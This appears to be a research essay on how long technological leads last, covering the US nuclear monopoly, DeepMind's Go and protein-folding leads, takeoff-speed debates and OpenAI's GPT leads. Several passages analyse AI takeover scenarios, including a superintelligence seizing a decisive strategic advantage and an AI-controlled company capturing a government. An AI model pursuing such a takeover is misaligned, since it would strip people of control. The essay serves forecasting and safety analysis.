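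The first atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano cited a thesis that put the cost of firebombing at about 5,000 pounds per death, which he converted to roughly 10,000 dollars. At that rate, causing the 100,000 deaths he attributed to each atomic bomb would have cost a billion dollars by firebombing. The United States spent about 1.8 billion dollars developing and building the bomb, or 0.9 billion for each of the two it dropped on Japan. Nuclear weapons were not ten times cheaper than firebombing until about 1950.

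In May 1949 a committee under an Air Force general gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff their first systematic estimate of what a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon 1949), known as the *Harmon Report*, estimated that the initial attack, on 70 cities, could kill as many as 2.7 million people, cause 4 million other casualties and severely damage oil refining. But the report concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control. The report deserves more weight than later guesses because it was written during the American nuclear monopoly for the commanders who would have had to plan the attack.

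American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In late 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates of between 5 and 20 years. Gordin explains that Groves knew the United States controlled 97% of the world's known uranium and thought Soviet industry was too backward to build a bomb. In September 1948, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb. The Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union, while Soviet agents had been inside the Manhattan Project. Groves also failed to account for Stalin's power to make an impoverished country put the bomb ahead of everything else. A government that expects its lead to last another five or ten years has little reason to start a war over it.

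American threats and offers achieved little. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Secretary of State James Byrnes joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" if Molotov kept stalling. Molotov joked back to show that the threat did not work. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would give up its bombs, an international agency would control nuclear technology, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. According to OSTI's *International control*, an American government history, the Soviet Union would not surrender its veto and abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December.

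People who believe the United States had a decisive advantage say the country chose not to use it. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, and for a few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argued that the stockpile was small because the government had decided not to exploit its advantage. The commenter thought that if wartime production had continued, a dozen well-maintained bombs on the Soviet capital and the main war factories would have forced a surrender. The Harmon committee's conclusion about 70 cities makes that claim hard to believe, though the committee did not consider whether a threat could have made Stalin give up his bomb programme while keeping his government.

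Other commenters thought the advantage had been only theoretical. The bombs travelled in slow propeller-driven aircraft that the new jet fighters could shoot down. Much of the Soviet nuclear programme was in places the Americans could not find, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response. The stockpile figures support this view for 1945 to 1947, when the United States had few bombs to use. By 1949, restraint explains more of why the United States did not use its advantage.

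Bostrom wrote only that the United States may have had, or been able to achieve, a decisive military advantage. He explained its restraint partly by the losses and expense of conquest and partly by how human organisations behave. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a small chance of a much larger one, and people plotting to seize power have to fear that some of them will turn on the rest. He expected a superintelligent AI to be less inhibited, and he expected a big enough technological lead to greatly reduce the losses and expense of conquest.

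Christiano was sceptical that a lead in AI would be decisive, but he guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was, and that two years would not have been enough. He regarded the bomb as an exception, because the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is so large that nobody could have started with a bomb slightly better than conventional explosives and improved it gradually. Even so, he estimated that nuclear weapons took about four years to pull well ahead of conventional explosives, roughly as long as the American monopoly lasted. The case therefore resembles Bostrom's moderate takeoff, in which one project may or may not gain a decisive lead, and is little evidence about a takeoff that lasts a week.

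One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* rejected the comparison with AI because software is trivial to mass-produce once somebody has written it. An AI leader might not have to wait four years for its stockpile, though its copies would need computers to run on. But it would face the danger of nuclear retaliation, which the United States did not face before 1949. Lawfare points out that Russia and the United States can each retaliate with nuclear weapons even after being hit first. An AI leader would have to overcome that ability before it could dictate terms to either country.

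## 2015 to 2024: Go and protein structure, where one team was far ahead

The strongest evidence that one AI team can get far ahead of all others comes from the board game Go and protein structure prediction. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, led in both.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A player has about 250 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can search every continuation. Before 2015 the best programs played like strong amateurs. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo did better. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and improved it by making it play against earlier versions of itself. It trained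 another network to estimate which side was winning. During a game, AlphaGo used the two networks to choose which lines of play to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Even when it gave Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, four extra stones at the start, it won 77% of their games. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, a result people had thought was at least ten years away. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016. That March, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

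In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe starting with a network that played at random. In each position, a search using the network usually found a better move than the network picked alone. They then trained the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game, which made the next round of searches stronger. They also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

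DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, on which a player d points ahead should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. Master, a later version that won 60 online games in a row against top professionals around New Year 2017, was rated 4,858. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training. The rating formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 87% of its games against Master, and it won 89 out of 100. By the same formula, Master would lose about one game in 630 to the version that had beaten Lee ten months earlier.

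In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In 100 games against the leading chess program, Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest. DeepMind used 5,000 of its chips to generate the practice games.

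### How soon others could play as well

On 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced its win over Fan, a vice-president of the Chinese company Tencent asked an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, whether he could build a Go program. Liu told Synced (2017), a technology publication, that he had needed to do some research first. By 4 March he had a demonstration program that played like an average amateur. Tencent put together a team of 13, and on 4 September their program, Fine Art, beat a professional eight times in a row. From mid-February 2017 it won around 90% of its online games against national and world champions. Liu said that Tencent more or less followed the design in DeepMind's published paper, with some improvements of its own, and that Fine Art needed less hardware than DeepMind had reported.

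In March 2017 Fine Art won all 11 of its games at a computer Go tournament in Japan, but Quartz noted that AlphaGo had not taken part. The two programs never played a public match, so they can be compared only by their results against people. In May, according to the American Go Association, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Fine Art and the Japanese program DeepZenGo had used similar techniques to reach about the top professional rank.

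Fine Art seems to have stayed about a year behind AlphaGo for as long as DeepMind kept improving it. Fine Art was reliably beating champions eleven months after AlphaGo beat Lee. By then DeepMind had Master, which it considered three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. In January 2018, a year after Master's winning streak, Fine Art won 30 of 34 games in which it gave professionals a two-stone head start. Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, lost one of these games in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. Online games are often fast and people play them less seriously, so these results are only a rough measure of the lag. But the ratings of DeepMind's own versions show that a program about a year behind AlphaGo would still have lost almost every game against it.

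AlphaGo Zero was easier to copy because doing so didn't require a collection of human games. A week after DeepMind published the method, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a nearly exact copy of the program without the trained network. Volunteers generated the practice games on hundreds of their own computers because he did not have DeepMind's chips.

Facebook had more hardware. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported that the company had started its own copy early that year. Facebook released the code and the trained network on 2 May. The team first announced that ELF OpenGo had beaten Leela Zero 200 times, then found that they had given Leela Zero too little time to think. They played the games again, and ELF OpenGo won 198 out of 200. It also won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. *ELF OpenGo* (Ma, Pinkerton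 and colleagues, 2019) updated this record to 20 wins in 20 games and described ELF OpenGo as the first open-source program to be convincingly superhuman. Tencent had meanwhile built PhoenixGo, which uses AlphaGo Zero's design, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In April 2018 PhoenixGo beat Fine Art in the final of a tournament in China, and Leela Zero came third.

Facebook's training run still needed 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then cut most of this computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, a program that overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 chips, or 1.4 chip-years.

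Wu had a fraction of DeepMind's resources but found a better way to train a Go program. He saved some of the computation by addressing a conflict in DeepMind's method. A network that predicts the winner learns only one result from each game, so it needs many quick games, but a network that picks moves learns more from slow, careful searches. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its turns, learned good moves only from those, and played the others fast. Wu also trained it to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, so that it could learn which area it had misjudged, not just that it had lost.

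Nobody knows whether ELF OpenGo or the early KataGo was as strong as AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had also retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017 and soon turned mostly to other problems. The dates of later rival programs are therefore better evidence of how long it took to catch up than of how those rivals would have done in a continuing race.

### Protein structure

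In *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested protein folding as another problem for similar techniques. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it in a laboratory can take months or years.

Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested every two years how well researchers can predict these shapes. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and give the competing groups only the order of the amino acids. Nobody can look up the answer or tune a program to it. Assessors then lay each prediction over the true shape and calculate a score called GDT:

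GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, and the other three percentages use limits of two, four and eight ångströms. If the four percentages were 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score would be their average, about 84. A prediction that scores around 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the contest in 2018. Within a year, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had a method that did better on the same proteins. DeepMind then replaced its design with an entirely different one, AlphaFold 2, which achieved a median score of 92.4 in November 2020. Baker's group came second, much further behind than it had been in 2018. The assessors' overall ranking, which adds up how far each group's predictions stood above the average, gave DeepMind 244.0 points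 and Baker's group 90.8. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method.

The other groups mainly lacked the method. Experimenters had put about 170,000 protein structures in a public database, and DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on a modest amount of hardware. DeepMind outlined how the system worked at a conference in December 2020. Baker's group used this outline and its own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Both teams published their papers on 15 July 2021. DeepMind also released the trained model, but not the code for training it. A consortium of academic and commercial researchers wrote its own training code, trained a copy from scratch and released it in June 2022 as OpenFold, which was as accurate as the original.

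In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. In a standard test it placed 76% of drug-like molecules to within two ångströms, while the latest system from Baker's group managed 42%. This time DeepMind published a description of the method but at first withheld the code. In September a start-up, Chai Discovery, released Chai-1, which scored 77%. In November DeepMind released its code for academic use, and within days researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which was similarly accurate and which companies could also use.

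In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that a new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with unfamiliar molecules. It did not release the model, the code or a full paper detailing the method, so rivals may find this lead harder to close than earlier ones.

### How the leads compare

| Leader | Lead at the start | First comparable rival | What the rival needed | Months between |
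|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 494 wins in 495 games against other programs | Fine Art, September 2016 | Paper, human games, a team of 13 | 11 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 60 wins in 60 games against professionals; Fine Art was winning about 90% a month later | Fine Art, January 2018 | Papers, its own research, Tencent's computers | 12 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 89 wins in 100 games against Master; no games against outside rivals | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | Paper, 2,000 graphics chips for two weeks | 6.5 |
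| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | 244.0 points against 90.8 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (close) | Conference talk, public data | 7.5 |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | The same | OpenFold, June 2022 (equal) | Paper, part of the code, public data | 19 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | 76% of molecules placed correctly against 42% | Chai-1, September 2024 | Paper, public data | 4 |

The figure for AlphaGo Zero understates DeepMind's lead. Master already used the same basic algorithm and network design in January 2017, nine months before DeepMind described them, so Facebook was about 16 months behind. Even with this correction, none of the leads lasted two years.

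Go and protein structure prediction were favourable problems for getting ahead because a game has a winner and a predicted structure can be scored, so a team could try a change and find out whether it had helped. DeepMind could assign many specialists and a lot of hardware to one such problem. It had plenty of competitors, including 30 teams invited to the 2017 Go tournament and dozens of groups at CASP, but few had comparable resources. Facebook was an exception in Go, and its program Darkforest came second in the 2016 tournament, according to Synced. Tencent's quick progress suggests that DeepMind's early lead existed partly because few large companies had tried.

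The conditions also made the leads easy to close. A follower knew exactly what to aim for and could measure how far away it was. It could generate its own practice games or download the protein data, and the published methods were simple enough for a small team to rebuild. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) released 20 million practice games and 1,500 intermediate versions of its network, so later researchers did not have to generate the games themselves.

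### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that it favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had put great weight on accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead with a simple design, whereas Hanson had expected AI to need parts from many companies. In two years, and without any self-improvement, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he thought progress in Go should have looked different if progress was going to be slow and widely shared even once AI became general.

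Hanson answered that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list. He considered AlphaGo Zero another good tool, but doubted it was the last one needed. In his experience, software that does many things combines so many tools that the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He therefore saw one more tool as little evidence either way.

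One reader replied that Hanson was treating weak evidence as no evidence, since this tool had replaced a complicated combination of others. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said they would change their mind if AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the relevant kind of evidence.

By that standard, the following years favored Yudkowsky's view. Language models gained a wide range of abilities largely because developers trained similar designs with more data and computing power. Yudkowsky later wrote that this took surprisingly little complexity, and that such systems might therefore reach human level or somewhat beyond without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary.

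Yudkowsky's point about a single laboratory has held up less well. He had written that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason must be Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise in using existing ideas, or both. Pascutto wrote a working copy in a week, Facebook trained a superhuman one on ordinary graphics chips, and Wu then trained another with fewer than 30 such chips. One of the existing ideas Yudkowsky mentioned, the *residual network*, had come from researchers at Microsoft, and in DeepMind's tests it added more than 600 Elo points. So part of DeepMind's lead depended on outside work. The simplicity that Yudkowsky took as a sign of fast local progress also made the progress easy to copy, because a simple, powerful method gives its discoverer a lasting advantage only if it stays secret or needs something that others can't get.

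### From one task to general ability

AlphaZero's success at three games is not good evidence that a lead in one task easily becomes a lead in many, because Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The network that played Go could not play chess. AlphaFold 2 was a different system again. DeepMind carried its staff, money and experience of running large projects from Go to proteins, and these advantages help explain why it led in both. They did not put it ahead everywhere, since OpenAI had the strongest language model in 2020, the year of DeepMind's biggest win in protein structure.

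A lead in one task is also likely to be larger than a lead in general ability, because a laboratory can pick a problem that few other rich companies are working on, as DeepMind did with both Go and proteins. To lead in general ability, a developer has to stay ahead in programming, search, translation and many other tasks that its competitors have strong reasons to fund.

A large lead in ordinary performance also doesn't guarantee victory over an opponent that is looking for weaknesses. By 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, with about 30 times as much training as it had needed to overtake ELF OpenGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained purely to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It beat KataGo, even though it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. This result is a reason not to assume that the most capable AI system would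 win every conflict, although a leader in general AI might have fewer blind spots, or might find and repair them faster.

These cases provide the least evidence about the part of the forecast that mattered most to Yudkowsky, which was that a general AI might be able to do AI research, so its lead could help produce a further lead. AlphaGo got better at Go by playing it, but it could not design AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's researchers designed it, and researchers at other companies could then read how they had done it.

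## 2018 to 2021: Whether a lead survives when everyone speeds up

In February 2018 Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* that whoever built the first extremely powerful general AI would have many well-funded competitors, unlike DeepMind in Go. Because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and nearly as useful, he expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy some years before the strongest ones existed, so no unknown project could catch the world unprepared.

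Christiano defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, which currently doubles about every 25 years. In a slow takeoff, it would double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. A takeoff lasting a few years is moderate on Bostrom's scale, so it could leave one project or several in front.

Christiano's argument about the size of a lead is economic. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and make enormous profits for six months. If the stronger AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the weaker one would already have brought a large military advantage, which its owner could have used to seize the stronger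 project's assets.

Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate. He thought a fast takeoff would be very likely if people were at first unable or unwilling to use AI in AI research and then suddenly started.

### Yudkowsky's reply of September 2021

Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, and the two men then argued about it in an online chat. Yudkowsky didn't care much about economic growth, since he expected AI to destroy the world before its effects showed up in the statistics. But several of his objections were about how far ahead one project could get.

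Yudkowsky argued that a rich industry can still leave an important approach almost unexplored. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world was spending on better ways to travel. Companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but he said no other medium-sized team with a big company's chips was trying to build a system just like it. This slightly overstates the case, because Facebook was working on Go too. Christiano replied that a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He thought it would be hard to pull ahead in the same way once an industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars, though he did not rule it out. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

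Yudkowsky also argued that a system built on 19 of 20 crucial insights may have far less than 95% of the final system's ability. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano agreed that a single missing trick often holds back an AI project, but he thought this seldom happened to the best projects because they had already found the easy improvements.

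Even smooth progress can leave two projects with very different abilities. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. When the leader reached 200, a follower one year behind would be at 66, and one six months behind would be at about 115. Christiano's argument works best if the follower is close enough to do most of what the leader can do.

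Yudkowsky also doubted that the weaker systems would earn the profits that were supposed to attract rivals, because regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology worked. This objection is strongest for cars and medicine. Yudkowsky himself named Codex, OpenAI's system for writing computer code, as a lightly regulated product whose income might jump.

The oldest disagreement was about self-improvement. Christiano argued that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a pile of uranium just below the threshold does not produce a slower explosion. They tried to find a bet to settle it and couldn't, because Yudkowsky's forecast allowed for years of steady progress before the end.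 Even if developers stayed within weeks of one another, as they did in the autumn of 2026, that would not refute his forecast.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff but argued that it could still produce a decisive lead. Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo said that a 30-year lead would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution and its aftermath.

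He rated countries on the Elo scale and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the world of 1910, enough to win about 90% of the time. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer side could keep shooting down planes until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the previous 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

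One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because Germany had small reserves and the industry of 1910 could not have made up the shortfall. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered Western Europe first and used its resources. Another reader made the more damaging objection that the 30-year figure applies to countries that are already large. Kokotajlo agreed that a small country or company would need a longer lead. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably conquer the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970.

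If everything happens 10 times faster, 30 years of progress takes 3 years. At 100 times faster, it takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. Kokotajlo therefore thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during a slow takeoff, and he regarded leads of that length as fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how a project could get ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. Each project chooses whether to publish its innovations or keep them private, and it can use everything public as well as its own private discoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the world finds and publishes 100 innovations a month, while one secretive project finds 5. After a year, the rest of the world can use 1,200 innovations and the project can use 1,260. The project is ahead despite making fewer than one in twenty of the discoveries, and its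 lead grows every month.

The model works only if the project can keep secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while technology sped up enormously, because the same kinds of people would work in the same kinds of institutions. England had tried to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but smugglers got blueprints and expertise past customs. Kokotajlo thought a company would find it easier to keep secrets than a whole economy did, and would need to do so for only a few years. In the meantime it could live on investors' money, as DeepMind did while losing about a billion dollars a year.

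Christiano disagreed about the money, since he still thought a project that hoarded its technology instead of selling it would fall behind. Fast growth makes this worse, because if the AI economy doubles every year, a fund that can pay for an eighth of all AI research now can pay for only a sixty-fourth three years later. Kokotajlo found this persuasive for private investors, but suggested that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the proceeds on a secret project. Another commenter pointed out that a company can sell the use of an innovation without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

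Kokotajlo sketched a takeoff in which the leading project starts a year ahead and loses half of that lead to spies, sales and leaks. He equated the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in Christiano's kind of future.

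### Kokotajlo's correction

Within a few months Kokotajlo found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he thought all his critics had missed. He explained it in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose the leader has 12 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains one idea a month. The leader is 12 months ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains ten ideas a month, and the same 12 ideas give the leader a lead of only 1.2 months. To stay 12 months ahead, the leader would need 120 ideas that the rival lacks.

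In the original argument, the lead a project needs shrinks from 30 years to 3 or less, while the lead it has is assumed to stay the same length. In fact, both shrink together, as the same invented numbers show.

| Speed of progress | Ideas the rival gains a month | Value of 12 private ideas | Lead needed for dominance | Private ideas needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1 | 12 months | 30 years | 360 |
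| 10 times faster | 10 | 1.2 months | 3 years | 360 |
| 100 times faster | 100 | about 4 days | 0.3 years | 360 |

A leader with 12 private ideas has one-thirtieth of what it needs for dominance at every speed, so acceleration alone brings it no closer. Kokotajlo said that holding a 3-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. A reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the idea lead in the first place. Kokotajlo thought it might, and said a better model would probably start from there.

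A leader can still pull away if it adds private ideas quickly enough. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He thought the leader would more realistically find perhaps 10% of its new ideas itself and get the other 90% from public research. Public research is then like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

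How much the lead shrinks depends on what share of the leader's progress comes from its own work. In this example, the leader again has 12 private ideas, and it gains ten ideas a month after the speed-up. The follower is assumed to get all the public ideas but find none itself, which favours the leader.

| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Ideas the follower gains a month | Idea lead after a year | Lead in time after a year |
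|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 24 | 2.7 months |
| 30% | 7 | 48 | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 5 | 72 | 14.4 months |

In the first row, the leader's lead in ideas doubles, but its lead in time falls from 12 months to less than 3. The leader would have to find about 45% of its new ideas itself to be 12 months ahead again at the end of the year.

These sums assume that any 12 new ideas make up for the 12 that the follower lacks. If one of the leader's secrets is the missing ingredient Yudkowsky had in mind, faster progress on everything else may not help the follower much. The correction is therefore most convincing if AI advances through many modest improvements, as Hanson and Christiano expected.

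### What survived the correction

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. He gave up the claim that the leader would probably keep such a lead for several years. He had thought that the leader could help preserve its lead by using ideas that nobody else had, attracting talent and investment, collecting more data from its customers, and lobbying for rules that kept competitors out. The leader could still do all of this, but the benefits would now have to outweigh the automatic shrinking of its lead. He told a commenter that his argument had been overturned and now led to something close to the opposite conclusion.

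He did think that if one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. With the invented numbers above, a leader with a 30% share would need 80 months to build a 3-year lead if progress were 10 times faster, or 8 months to build a 0.3-year lead if it were 100 times faster. His claim is therefore plausible near the top of his range of speeds, but doubtful near the bottom unless the company's share rises along the way.

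A major country could more easily have a share that large. To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He also agreed that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. Christiano's objection was about companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI systems, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism.

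Secrecy might also matter more than the correction suggests. One commenter argued that if technology speeds up and spying does not, a project can hoard more ideas before any of them leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. He still felt a decisive lead was "more likely this time around than it was in the past… probably".

Whether a lead survives depends on how much of the leader's acceleration comes from research that its rivals can use too. A company that gets nine-tenths of its ideas from public research loses most of its lead, measured in months, when that research speeds up. If each project's own AI does most of its research and the results stay private, as in several forecasts from 2024 onwards, the follower stays roughly as many months behind as it was at the start.

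## 2020 to January 2025: How long the leads of GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 lasted

OpenAI led in language models three times between 2020 and 2024, with GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1. It published the method behind GPT-3 but withheld most of what it knew about making the other two, so these cases include leads with and without open research for rivals to copy. Many later models, including some that anyone can download, have long since surpassed all three.

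### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that learned by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The fullest account of how others caught up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies by Ben Cottier.

DeepMind finished a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. The 19 months between the two papers therefore overstate OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had also been slow to publish. Cottier estimates that its paper could have appeared about four months earlier, which would make the lead about 11 months.

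DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they did not realise how useful one would be, or how predictably language models improve with size, until they saw GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that, if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, another developer would have taken about six months to discover this, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

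Other followers struggled to reproduce GPT-3 even though OpenAI had described its design and settings. OpenAI had not released the training code or the trained model. A follower also had to pay for a large cluster of chips and keep it working efficiently on a single model, which few engineers knew how to do. The volunteer collective EleutherAI copied OpenAI's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. By February 2022 it had trained a model with 20 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had.

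Meta succeeded in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, with OPT-175B. *OPT*, the paper that introduced the model, called it comparable to GPT-3, and Cottier found it about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests. Better chips and public software had made the work much cheaper by then. Cottier estimates the final training run cost Meta about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI.

Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had released a clearly better model for anyone to download.

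### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research company SemiAnalysis, gives the delay as 218 days. ChatGPT came out in between, in November 2022, with a weaker model. OpenAI therefore already had GPT-4 while rivals were hurrying to respond to ChatGPT.

GPT-4 was far ahead when it appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The best language model from another developer had scored 70.7%, or 75.2% with tuning for the test. GPT-4 also solved 67.0% of a set of short programming problems, compared with 26.2% for the best outside language model without special tuning.

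This time OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, amount of computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Rivals knew that GPT-4 was a Transformer and that OpenAI had refined it using people's ratings of its answers. They had to work out the rest while also paying for a much larger training run than before.

One thing OpenAI had learned was how to avoid expensive mistakes. A developer cannot repeat a run of that size until the settings are right. OpenAI therefore trained small models, measured their prediction error L at different amounts of computation C, and fitted the curve

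L(C) = aC^b + c

where a, b and c are constants. From models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, it predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. A follower without such a method risked spending millions of dollars on a run that disappointed.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports results on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Judging by those results, Anthropic had a model clearly better than GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, by March 2024. That was 12 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and 19 months after it finished training it. OpenAI's real lead was 19 months if Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus as soon as training ended, and 12 months if Anthropic also waited seven months after training.

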